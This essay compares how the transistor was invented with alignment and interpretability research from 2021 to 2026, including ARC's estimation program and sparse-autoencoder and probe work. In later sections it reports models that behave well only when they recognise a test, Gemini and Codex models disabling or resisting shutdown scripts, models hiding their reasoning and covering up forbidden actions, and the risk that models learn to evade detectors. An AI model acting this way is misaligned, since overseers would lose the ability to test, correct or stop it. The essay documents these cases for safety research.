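In the 1960s two American agencies tried to measure how much technology owes to research with a practical goal, and got nearly opposite answers. The Defense Department's *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) covered twenty pieces of military equipment, including the Minuteman missile, a transport aircraft and a howitzer. Teams of specialists compared each one with the equipment it replaced and traced what was new back to "events," each a new idea together with the work of testing it. Of the 710 events they described, 61 percent were meant to meet the requirements of a specific system. Only a handful came from basic research that nobody had directed at a practical problem.

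The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned a study in response. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covered five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (trapping molecules in a frozen gas to study them). It classified about 70 percent of the events behind these innovations as "nonmission" research, which had no practical goal.

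One reason for the difference is that the studies covered different periods. The Hindsight teams counted only events after 1945, while the TRACES researchers went back as far as the 1850s. In TRACES, 70 percent of the nonmission events happened at least twenty years before the innovation, compared with 38 percent of the mission-oriented ones. A study covering only the twenty years before each innovation would have missed most of the nonmission research.

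But the twenty-year limit cannot be the whole explanation. About 70 of every 100 events in TRACES were nonmission research, and a twenty-year limit would leave 21 of them. If the limit removed the other 30 events at the rate for mission-oriented research, about 19 would remain. Nonmission research would still account for roughly half of the remaining events, far more than a handful.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. A new missile is mostly an improvement on the last one. The Hindsight teams counted only the improvements and left out everything the older missile already relied on, including Newton's laws. The electron microscope and the pill were new kinds of things, so more of the science behind them counted as new. Each agency had also picked cases of the kind it funded.

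The two studies would describe the transistor's history differently. Under Hindsight's rules, it would begin in 1945 with Shockley's field-effect calculation, and a good share of the work would be aimed at making an amplifier. Under TRACES' rules, it would include Faraday's silver sulfide, the Hall effect, Wilson's theory and Teal's doctoral thesis, and curiosity would be the motive for a clear majority of the events. Both studies also counted every event equally, so the invention of the transistor could count for no more than an improvement to a fuse.

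The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering reported findings about the transistor that are more useful than its totals. It found that most of the research behind transistor technology was independent of any particular weapon, but that the people guiding the research knew in detail what problems design engineers faced. It added that people who wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier but knew no wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. So the study most favorable to research with a practical goal came close to Nelson's conclusion about this case.

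### Judging from successes

Both studies started from technology that worked and traced it backward, so they cannot show which kind of research is more likely to succeed. Suppose seven out of ten important inventions came from research with a target and the other three from research without one. If there were 700 projects with a target and 30 without, then 1% of the targeted projects succeeded, compared with 10% of the others.

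The transistor is a single success at a very unusual laboratory, so it can show that a way of working can succeed, but not how often it does. Invention & Technology remarks that people can cite Bell Labs in support of almost any view of research, from strong leadership to loose management.

Before the war, Lilienfeld, Hilsch and Pohl, Becker, and Shockley and Brattain all wanted a solid amplifier, but none of them got a useful one, so wanting it was not enough. After the radar work, the teams at Bell Labs and near Paris both wanted the amplifier and got it. The Purdue team was not looking for it and missed it. These cases are still a very small sample, but they are better evidence than Bell's success alone.

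Some Bell programs with firm targets ended badly. In the 1930s its researchers found that one type of radio wave should travel through a round metal pipe with less loss as its frequency rises. At wavelengths of a few millimeters, a single pipe could carry hundreds of thousands of telephone calls. The laboratory worked on this pipe, called a millimeter waveguide, for decades. It had to be almost perfectly straight, because bends turned the wave into other types that faded quickly. By the mid-1970s engineers had tested several miles of it in New Jersey, and it worked well.

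The company never put the waveguide into commercial service, because optical fiber was overtaking it. Narayanamurti and colleagues describe how Charles Kao, who worked for another company, predicted that light could carry signals over long distances through sufficiently pure glass, and pressed manufacturers to make it. A thin fiber that goes around corners is much easier to install than a straight pipe. The waveguide engineers had met their target, but that target was a pipe, and the company needed a cheap way to carry a great many calls. Nobody could have planned for laser light in the 1950s, since the first laser dates from 1960. Bell was also working on fiber by the 1970s, so the company could switch even though the waveguide program could not.

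### What made the amplifier a useful target

Six conditions seem to have helped, though the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

The best-supported condition for the program's success is that the materials and much of the theory were ready. The group learned far more from Shockley's failure with silicon in 1945 than from his earlier one with copper oxide, although Bardeen, who was new, deserves part of the credit. This condition is awkward for planners because the radar program, rather than Kelly, brought it about. Without radar, Kelly's target might have been ten years too early.

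The group also had a quick and decisive test. Bardeen and Brattain could measure a device's input and output power in an afternoon, and if the ratio of output to input was above one, they had an amplifier. The result did not depend on their understanding of how the device worked, which at first was partly wrong about the path of the holes. The test did not cover everything, since the device of November 21 passed it but was too slow for speech. Kelly's other goal, replacing the relay, had no such test, because no quick measurement could show that a new switch met all the requirements of a telephone exchange.

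A definite guess about which mechanism will work seems to help a research program, as long as the program can continue after abandoning it. Kelly asked for a function without specifying a mechanism, and the waveguide and the four-layer diode on which Shockley staked his company both show the danger of specifying one. But Jewett chose a mechanism in 1910, a stream of electrons, and it served AT&T very well. Shockley's field effect was also a specific mechanism, and even its failure was useful.

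The triode was more useful to the group as a standard for what an amplifier should do than as a guide to building one. It had shown that amplifiers were possible and valuable, and engineers already had circuits to put them in. But it did not prove that a solid could amplify, which some of Shockley's colleagues doubted, and it misled the people who tried to copy its grid before the war.

If the amplifier had failed, Bell could still have expected better rectifiers and other devices. Nelson thinks this made the program attractive to the company. The semiconductor researchers had about two years without pressure for practical results. But the company's secure income may have mattered just as much. Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* attributes the laboratory's stable funding to government regulation of its parent company, AT&T. After AT&T's breakup in 1984,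 managers found it hard to justify research that might not pay off within several years. The transistor program had both advantages, so their effects are hard to separate. The group near Paris, working for a Westinghouse subsidiary, built its transistor without Bell's income, so perhaps neither advantage was necessary for the invention itself.

The last weeks of 1947 provide good evidence that freedom to change route helped. Bardeen and Brattain changed the material, the design and the operating principle within about a month. Later the group had less of this freedom, and it lost Bardeen. But freedom was not enough by itself, since Shockley had plenty of it in the summer of 1947 and used it to study dislocations.

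## Alignment theory that works back from a stated goal, 2021 to 2026

Developers train AI systems instead of writing out how they should behave. Modern systems are neural networks, long calculations with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program scores the network's output, adjusts the weights slightly to raise the score, and repeats this many times. The resulting network scores well, but its developers mostly do not know how. It may have learned to do what they want, or it may have learned to get high scores by any means that works, including hiding whatever testers would penalize. The two can look the same in tests. This matters most for highly capable systems, which might behave well only until they could stop people from correcting them.

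### The dispute over method

Researchers disagree about whether to start from that problem or from questions they can answer now. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares most of the field to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on a central problem, learns why it is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob picks something easier, gets some small results and keeps his funding. It is easier to see that Bob has results than to measure whether they make AI safer, so over time the field fills up with people like him. Wentworth adds that many researchers who glimpse the hard part see no way to begin, turn back within seconds and justify it afterward. He would recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc,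 who in his experience do see ways to begin, and give them a community of their own.

This explains how a field could drift toward easy problems, but Wentworth acknowledges that he assumes rather than argues that those problems are the wrong ones. His advice also requires somebody to know where the bottlenecks are.

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician by training, doubts that anybody knows enough to plan a whole route to alignment. In *Alignment is not all you need*, he argues that people have very little idea what highly capable AI will look like, which kinds of misalignment will matter, or what researchers will understand in a few years. A complete plan made today can use only today's ideas, so planners, too, end up searching where it is easiest to look. He takes as his model the physics of 1900 to 1925, when physicists patched together a theory of the atom that they admitted made little sense.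 Heisenberg then turned its tables of numbers into a much better theory. Vaintrob thinks physicists could have made their discoveries in many different orders, as long as they kept testing and refining. He wants alignment researchers to explore what is still poorly understood before they choose a route, while avoiding topics too remote from any use.

The best reply, which one reader raised, is that physicists could test their ideas as often as they liked. Vaintrob answered that experiments on neural networks are even easier, which is true of current networks. But Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that a theory of how AI systems think must eventually work the first time a system could actually seize power, and no laboratory can fully reproduce that situation. Soares also wants much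 more science of AI, but he expects it to make systems more capable before it makes them safer, so he would rather stop development altogether.

Both Wentworth and Vaintrob could find support in the history of Bell Labs. Physicists neglected surface states until a failed amplifier made them important, but nobody planning an amplifier in 1936 would have listed minority carriers as something to study. Replying to Vaintrob, the LessWrong writer Raemon proposed that a plan should reason back from the key problems and also move forward through nearby goals that give reasonably good feedback. The Alignment Research Center has tried to do both.

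### How ARC got to its present plan

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit, in 2021. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* puts the effort at one to ten full-time researchers. At first, ARC's researchers worked almost entirely on paper. They rejected an idea as soon as anyone could tell a plausible story about how it would eventually fail, which let them consider many ideas quickly. ARC acknowledged that this approach might miss methods that depend on how real networks are built.

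ARC's early goal was to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. Suppose a company trains a system to guard a diamond and rewards it whenever the cameras show the diamond in place. The system could earn the same reward by protecting the diamond or by tampering with the cameras. In late 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the task into three steps: define what counts as an explanation of a network's behavior, find explanations for the behaviors that matter, and check whether a particular action happened for the usual reason. ARC hoped for significant progress on the first and third steps within six months, and saw the second as the main technical risk.

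The checking step became "mechanistic anomaly detection," which ARC's Mark Xu discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). Work on it has gone badly, and ARC has mostly set it aside. Michael Winer, describing the current plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, 2026), writes that he cannot say even roughly how anomaly detection would work and doubts that any colleague can. A step that looked manageable in 2022 is now one of the vaguest in the plan, which supports Vaintrob's warning about planning too far ahead.

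### From catastrophe to a mathematics problem

The current plan starts from its goal, an AI system whose chance of causing a catastrophe is acceptably small. To train such a system, developers need to estimate that chance so they can adjust the weights to reduce it. The obvious way to estimate it is to run the system on many random inputs and count the catastrophes.

Testing on random requests fails if catastrophes are rare. Suppose a system does something catastrophic on one request in a billion. A service that answers a billion requests a day would have about one catastrophe a day. A tester who tried a billion random requests would expect to see about one catastrophe, but would have a 37 percent chance of seeing none. After a million tests without a catastrophe, the tester could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about three in a million, which is 3,000 times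 the true rate.

*ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that in such cases a tester can do better by guessing zero than by running tests. If the true probability is *p*, a guess of zero has a squared error of *p*². An average over *N* random samples has an expected squared error of about *p*/*N*, so sampling is more accurate only when *N* is greater than 1/*p*, which here is a billion.

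Knowing how the system works could make the problem much easier. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025), by Eric Neyman and colleagues, gives a larger version of this example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a thousand. The probability of catastrophe is then one in a billion. A hundred thousand samples would show each condition about a hundred times, enough to estimate the product to within roughly 20 percent. But the samples could not establish that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a thousand, a million times higher. The tester has to learn from the network itself how the conditions are related.

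ARC therefore wants to estimate a network's behavior from its weights, using methods it calls mechanistic, a term it has not formally defined. Winer's working rule is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. For example, a network with 30 yes-or-no inputs has about a billion possible input combinations. If a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0, but a hundred tested combinations all give 1, a sampler would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would put it at a hundred in a billion until there was an explanation of why the other combinations should also give 1. This approach makes more sense for a network that might be deceiving its testers, since such a network would behave differently on untested inputs, than for an ordinary network, where it seems perverse.

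### The Matching Sampling Principle

In 2025 ARC turned this hope into a conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that for any type of network there is a mechanistic method that does at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computing, when given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and no human needs to understand it.

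In the formal version, part of the network's input is a fixed context and the rest is random. The method has to estimate the network's average output over the random part. It may take about as long as running the network on 1/*ε*² samples, where *ε* sets the accuracy, and it must satisfy

mean of (*G* − *μ*)² ≤ *ε*² × mean of *σ*²

Here *G* is the estimate, *μ* is the true average output and *σ*² is the variance of the output. Both means are taken over randomly chosen contexts. With *ε* = 0.01, the method has to match the accuracy of averaging 10,000 samples. Using many contexts prevents cheating, because an "explanation" for a single context could simply contain the answer.

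An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that reading its code teaches you nothing you couldn't learn by running it. Training could conceivably produce a network like that, so ARC wants to build the explanation during training, recording each piece of structure as it appears. Neyman and colleagues conjecture that this need not take more computation than the training itself, which would roughly double the total needed to make the system.

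ARC started with untrained networks, where the weights are random and, as its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* notes, there is no structure to explain. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which a mathematician proves the first case and then shows that each case implies the next. Random networks are part of the first case. The next step is to follow a network through training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

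This chain is far more specific than Kelly's reasoning in 1945. Kelly chose a subject and left the problems to the people he hired, while ARC has reasoned from preventing catastrophes to a specific problem about the average output of a random network.

### What ARC has proved and tried

The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and, in the usual design, replaces a negative total with zero. The task is to calculate the network's average output when its inputs are random numbers that follow a bell curve.

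In the first layer, each unit's total also follows a bell curve centered on zero, with a spread *σ* that can be calculated from the weights. Replacing negative totals with zero gives an average of *σ*/√(2π), or about 0.4*σ*, so the average can be found without running the network. In later layers, the totals depend on one another and no longer follow exact bell curves. The algorithm therefore passes a set of statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones describe spread and correlation, and higher-order ones describe departures from a bell curve. Tracking more orders usually makes the estimate more accurate but always takes more computation.

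Wu and colleagues proved that for networks of fixed depth and large width *n*, their best method's running time grows as *n*/*ε*², compared with *n*²/*ε*² for sampling. The proof covers a restricted class of networks and fairly demanding levels of accuracy. In experiments with layers 256 units wide, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers (those between input and output) and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. For networks with eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

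They also tested rare events, using a network that gave a positive answer only when a value passed a high threshold. With about as much computing as 5,695 samples would take, the method had a typical error under 30 percent for events as rare as one in 570,000. It beat every alternative they tried for events as rare as about one in 57 million. This is very good evidence that calculation can estimate the likelihood of events that sampling would almost certainly miss, though only in small random networks and for events considerably more common than one in a billion.

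Depth is a serious problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers, *n* the number of units in each layer, and *K* the highest order of cumulant. With 256 units per layer, each extra order should cut the error by a factor of about 64 in a network with four hidden layers, but only about 8 in one with 32.

In 2026 ARC ran a public contest to find better methods. The first prize round used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. The organizers wrote in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best entries tended to be variations on sampling. They then changed the networks to 16 layers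 of 1,024 units to make ARC's kind of method more competitive. By the conjectured formula, that brings the factor back to 64. The Matching Sampling Principle requires a mechanistic method that works at 32 layers too, and Wu and colleagues list great depth as an open problem.

Trained networks have been harder still. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny ones, some of which pick out the second-largest number in a list. ARC counts such a network as explained when someone can calculate its accuracy from the weights at least as efficiently as by sampling. Its researchers more or less understand one with 32 weights, which handles lists of three numbers. For lists of ten, they studied a network with 432 weights that is right 95.3 percent of the time. They worked out what five of its 16 internal units do and used what they learned to build a better network by hand. But they still could not calculate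 the original's accuracy well enough, and the largest commercial systems have billions of times as many weights.

### Obstacles that ARC's own researchers name

David Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left very skeptical of the full plan. His main worry in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) is that some behavior has no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and an explanation has to accept this as a brute fact. But an explanation that also accepts as a brute fact that the model behaves well when asked to would miss a model that behaves well only to avoid being caught. Matolcsi saw no way to decide which facts an explanation should be allowed to accept. He also feared that a search for explanations would waste effort on connections the model had never made, such as deriving the law of gravity for a model that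 has only learned that apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth.

Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, replied that the plan no longer needs such a line. The explanation should start with simple facts about the outside world, taken from data, and account for everything the network computes from them. It is a very complicated fact that a model always behaves well, so the method should derive it from simpler facts where possible. This position is clearer than ARC's in 2025 but also more ambitious, because the method must now explain everything the network has learned. Christiano welcomes this partly because failure would be easier to recognize.

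In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

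Even complete success would not settle what the system should be aligned to, which Winer calls the most neglected part of the agenda. One of Christiano's readers objected that a network's weights determine what it computes, but not which of its actions serve a person's purposes. Christiano's approach is to estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. That would catch many attempts to take control but, as he says, it could miss one that left investigators nothing to notice.

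### The six conditions that helped Bell Labs

Bell's physicists had good materials and much of the theory when they started. ARC studies neural networks, which are in some ways better material than germanium because researchers can read every weight and repeat any run exactly. But its theory is well developed only for random networks. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of the structure it wants to detect, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag."

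Anyone can test ARC's mathematics quickly and decisively by comparing an estimator's error with that of sampling. Wu and colleagues checked their estimator against 17 billion samples. If every sample from a large AI system needed a careful investigation, nobody could directly check an estimate of one catastrophe in a billion this way. ARC can therefore measure only its progress on a substitute, whereas Bardeen and Brattain could measure the power gain they were aiming for.

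The program also has a definite guess about how to proceed, and it could continue if that guess were wrong. Cumulants work well in wide random networks, but Neyman and colleagues did not expect them to work even for a two-layer network with a trained second layer, and were already developing another method for that case.

Bell's engineers knew that amplifiers were possible because they had used triodes for thirty years. Alignment researchers have no equivalent, since nobody has shown how to make a superhuman AI system reliably safe. ARC can point out that mathematicians have nearly always found explanations for surprising patterns, but the things they explained were much simpler than a trained network. Sampling gives ARC a standard to beat, as the triode did for Bell, but it does not prove that anyone can beat it.

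ARC's program might produce something useful even if it fails. Matolcsi thinks the work has a decent chance of yielding a practical technique, and one of his former colleagues expects a sound mathematical account of explanations to be valuable whatever happens to the larger plan. Better estimates of rare failures would surely have uses too. But ARC is small, and Christiano is trying to finish before AI systems make his researchers' work obsolete, whereas Bell's semiconductor group had about two years without pressure for practical results.

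ARC has plenty of freedom to change its approach and has done so. Since 2022 it has set aside anomaly detection and its search for a general formal language of explanations, and taken up rare events and then random networks. Neyman writes that in 2025, after adopting the more specific goal of outperforming sampling, ARC made its fastest theoretical progress since at least 2022. Only its insistence on mechanistic methods has not changed, and the contest results give some reason to question that insistence.

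### When AI systems can do the mathematics

AI systems can now do much of the mathematics such a plan calls for, and they do best when somebody can state the task exactly. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster progress on such tasks favors a program that has already reduced a vague goal to precise problems. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) encouraged contestants to use language models and said that it could now work on some of its core problems by improving a numerical score. ARC is also hiring someone to automate as much of its own work as possible.

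Faster mathematics would help even if the plan is wrong. An AI system might prove that no method can match sampling in deep random networks, and ARC could then abandon or revise the principle without first spending years on it.

The contest also revealed a difficulty with handing problems to others. ARC wanted mechanistic methods, but the score measured only accuracy and compute, and many contestants used sampling. The rules allowed any method, and ARC did want to know what worked best. But the same score would also reward an AI system for accuracy and low compute, whether or not its method taught ARC what it hoped to learn. ARC cannot easily score how mechanistic a method is, because it has no formal definition of the word. It also needs to understand the winning method well enough to adapt it to trained networks, and it was unsure whether entries written mainly by language models would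 teach it anything general.

Choosing the target is harder to hand over to AI. A computer can check a proof about the average output of a random network, but not whether studying that average is a sensible step toward preventing catastrophes, or whether a catastrophe detector covers everything people would want to prevent. Christiano expects that AI systems' strategic and conceptual work may remain "slop" for some time, only good enough to look convincing. If so, faster mathematics could make Wentworth's problem worse, because researchers would get quicker results on precisely stated questions and have even less reason to ask whether those were the right questions.

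## Interpretability research: from explaining networks to tools with a deadline

Interpretability researchers, who study how a neural network's internal workings produce its behavior, had this problem well before AI could do their mathematics. In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind spent months improving a precisely defined number without learning whether the improvement was useful. The field is experimental and began with the goal of explaining networks completely, in terms people could understand. By the end of 2026 two of its leading groups had replaced that goal with building tools that might soon make AI safer.

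### Features and sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. Researchers can read all of them, but the raw numbers mean nothing to a person. Early on, researchers planned to break the network into understandable parts and then work out how those parts produce its behavior.

The obvious place to start was with a network's individual units, or neurons. But many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described superposition as the problem Anthropic's interpretability team had to solve before it could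 build anything larger.

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that tries to separate the overlapping patterns. It approximates the list of activations *x* as a sum:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is currently present. Training reduces both the error in reconstructing *x* and the number of features active at once. Some of Google DeepMind's autoencoders had about 131,000 features, nearly all of them at zero on any given word. To find out what a feature means, researchers look at the passages that activate it.

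An autoencoder can find concepts that researchers had not thought of, because they do not have to choose the concepts in advance. If each feature had matched a concept the model really used, researchers would have had something like a parts list for the network.

### Losing to a simpler method

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team measured progress by the reconstruction error for a given number of active features, and found designs that lowered it. But nobody knew how low the error had to be, or what lowering it would make possible. Nanda said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he had not learned much in the first half of that year.

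The team then looked for a practical task on which autoencoders ought to have an advantage. In work published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests using the activations of a version of Gemma 2, a model Google lets anyone download. Some requests included a jailbreak, text designed to get around a model's refusals.

The team compared autoencoders with linear probes, which are among the simplest detectors. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training on labeled examples sets the weights so that the total is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Because a probe can use any mixture of activations, the team expected it to pick up quirks of the training examples. They expected a detector limited to a few autoencoder features to rely on meaningful concepts, and so to work better on unfamiliar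 requests.

The team trained the detectors on 4,046 examples that included four jailbreaks. It then tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources, with two jailbreaks not in the training set. Some harmless requests contained alarming text but only asked the model to do something like repeat it in capital letters, so a detector could not succeed just by spotting alarming words.

Smith and colleagues scored each detector by how often it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training examples and more than 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Single features usually did much worse and could not fit even the training examples. A detector using about 20 features fitted the training examples but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training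 of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The autoencoders also lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its score on unfamiliar requests fell by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the further-trained autoencoders. With a drop of that size, the probe ranks about one pair in twenty incorrectly, while the original probe got almost none wrong.

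The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, because they had helped the team clean up its data. One of the features that best separated the two sets of examples responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. After the team fixed this, the linear probe could no longer learn to rely on question marks. However, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that simpler methods could uncover such flaws about as well. They also tried autoencoders in conditions that should have favored them, such as scarce or mislabeled data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, reports no consistent advantage even there, and suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful an autoencoder is.

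Smith and colleagues could not tell why their autoencoders had performed worse. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of concepts, the autoencoders might have missed some of the concepts, or the accidental quirks might have had features as clear as the meaningful ones. In this respect, the failure was more like Shockley and Brattain's failure with copper oxide than Shockley's later failure with silicon.

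Nanda's team still thought autoencoders worked well when researchers do not know what is happening in a model and want ideas to test, though simpler tools tend to work better once researchers know which concept they want to detect or change. The team cut back its research on autoencoders because the field had invested in them hoping for much more.

### A deadline and a method

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, set a target for the company to be able to detect most problems in AI models reliably by 2027 (Gülen 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*). In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he argued that nobody can stop AI from advancing, but people can influence the order in which they build things. Interpretability therefore had to come soon enough to be useful.

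The date was ambitious. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years to reliably understand the inside of a model. The target date and this estimate could both be right if detecting a problem requires much less than full understanding. Like Kelly's wish for a solid amplifier, the target specified a function and left the mechanism open. But an engineer can measure whether a device amplifies, whereas measuring what share of a model's problems a detector has found requires already knowing all the problems.

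*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind in December 2025, offered a way to measure progress. Each project starts from an end goal, or "North Star," such as stopping future models from behaving differently in tests. Those models do not exist yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task, something they can measure on today's models that should show progress toward the goal. They then try the simplest methods first.

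Their main example was the work of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. To counter this, Lindsey's team recorded the activations for two prompts, roughly "you are in a test" and "you are talking to a real user," and took the difference, which is called a steering vector. When the team subtracted this vector from the model's activations during the tests, the rate rose to about 8 percent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this method.

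Researchers at Google investigated one model's behavior by reading its written reasoning, without needing access to its internals. While working through a set of math problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Its reasoning suggested that it could not reconcile the instruction to finish the problems with the instruction to allow shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. But the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted, so an explanation for one model's behavior may not apply to another.

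Nanda's team also allows some research driven by curiosity. It advises researchers to start with something likely to matter, such as strange behavior in a new model, and explore it for a fixed period, ideally two weeks. They should then look for a proxy task that confirms what they have found, and usually move on if there isn't one.

Lindsey found such tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. The Sonnet experiment began when his team wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward treating its situation as real. In another of his projects, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is before they found anything to measure. Google DeepMind accepts that this approach works for Lindsey, but attributes his success partly to unusually good judgment and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

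### The case for full understanding

By then, Nanda thought the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead, as Robert Wiblin reported after an interview. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, disagreed. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argued that a method nobody understands may stop working without warning, and that the most powerful future AI systems will probably be very different from today's. Knowing why a method works would help researchers judge whether it will work on a new kind of system.

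Gao also thinks there can be good tests of full understanding. Researchers can write down what a feature responds to, replace its activations with the ones the description predicts, and see whether the model gets worse. Or they can remove everything outside the part of the network that supposedly explains a behavior, and check that the behavior survives. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to start with weaker ones, but the methods have a lot of room to improve.

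Gao points to progress. In 2022, researchers traced one simple behavior of a language model to more than two dozen attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved more than 1,500. Gao and his colleagues can explain behaviors of about the same complexity with half a dozen channels and neurons. To do this, they train new networks with very few connections, whereas the 2022 researchers explained an existing network. Gao admits that this makes the two results hard to compare.

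Shockley's group made a similar choice when it studied silicon and germanium, although other managers wanted it to work on the messy selenium and copper oxide used in telephone equipment. Nanda's team is closer to those managers, since it sees a risk that results from small, artificial models won't carry over to the best ones. The transistor's history supports Gao's approach. But Bell could then build its amplifier out of germanium, while AI companies are unlikely to replace their products with Gao's sparse networks. Nanda's team also sees no sign that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough. Gao hopes researchers will learn from easy networks how to explain the difficult ones.

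One reader objected that no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind, and that a researcher would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the network to answer even one question with certainty. If Gao would settle for merely good explanations, the reader saw little reason to call his program ambitious rather than pragmatic.

Another reader made what is probably the best argument for Gao's side. If developers train a model to satisfy a detector, the model may learn to evade the detector instead of behaving better, which limits how much they can train against any practical tool. Someone who understood the cause of the problem could correct the cause instead, and an explanation might also be harder for the model to evade than a detector.

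### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team, whose main aim had long been complete explanation, has moved closer to Nanda's position. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had turned toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but the team still does basic research, for instance on how models generalize from their training.

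Part of the reason is that other ways of watching models are getting worse. Developers often look for misbehavior in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators also want to know why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

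Lindsey is more optimistic about tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced the most striking of these, which replaces the features of a sparse autoencoder with ordinary sentences. The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first describes a list of activations in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals.

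The descriptions became more informative as training went on in all three Claude models that the team tried. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed these cases with other methods. AI agents asked to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model also did better with the tool than without it.

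A second tool, the Jacobian lens, shows which concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts, but some positions are so noisy that they spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the activations into groups, made a separate table for each, and largely discarded the groups that gave poor readings. In their preliminary tests, the new version was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

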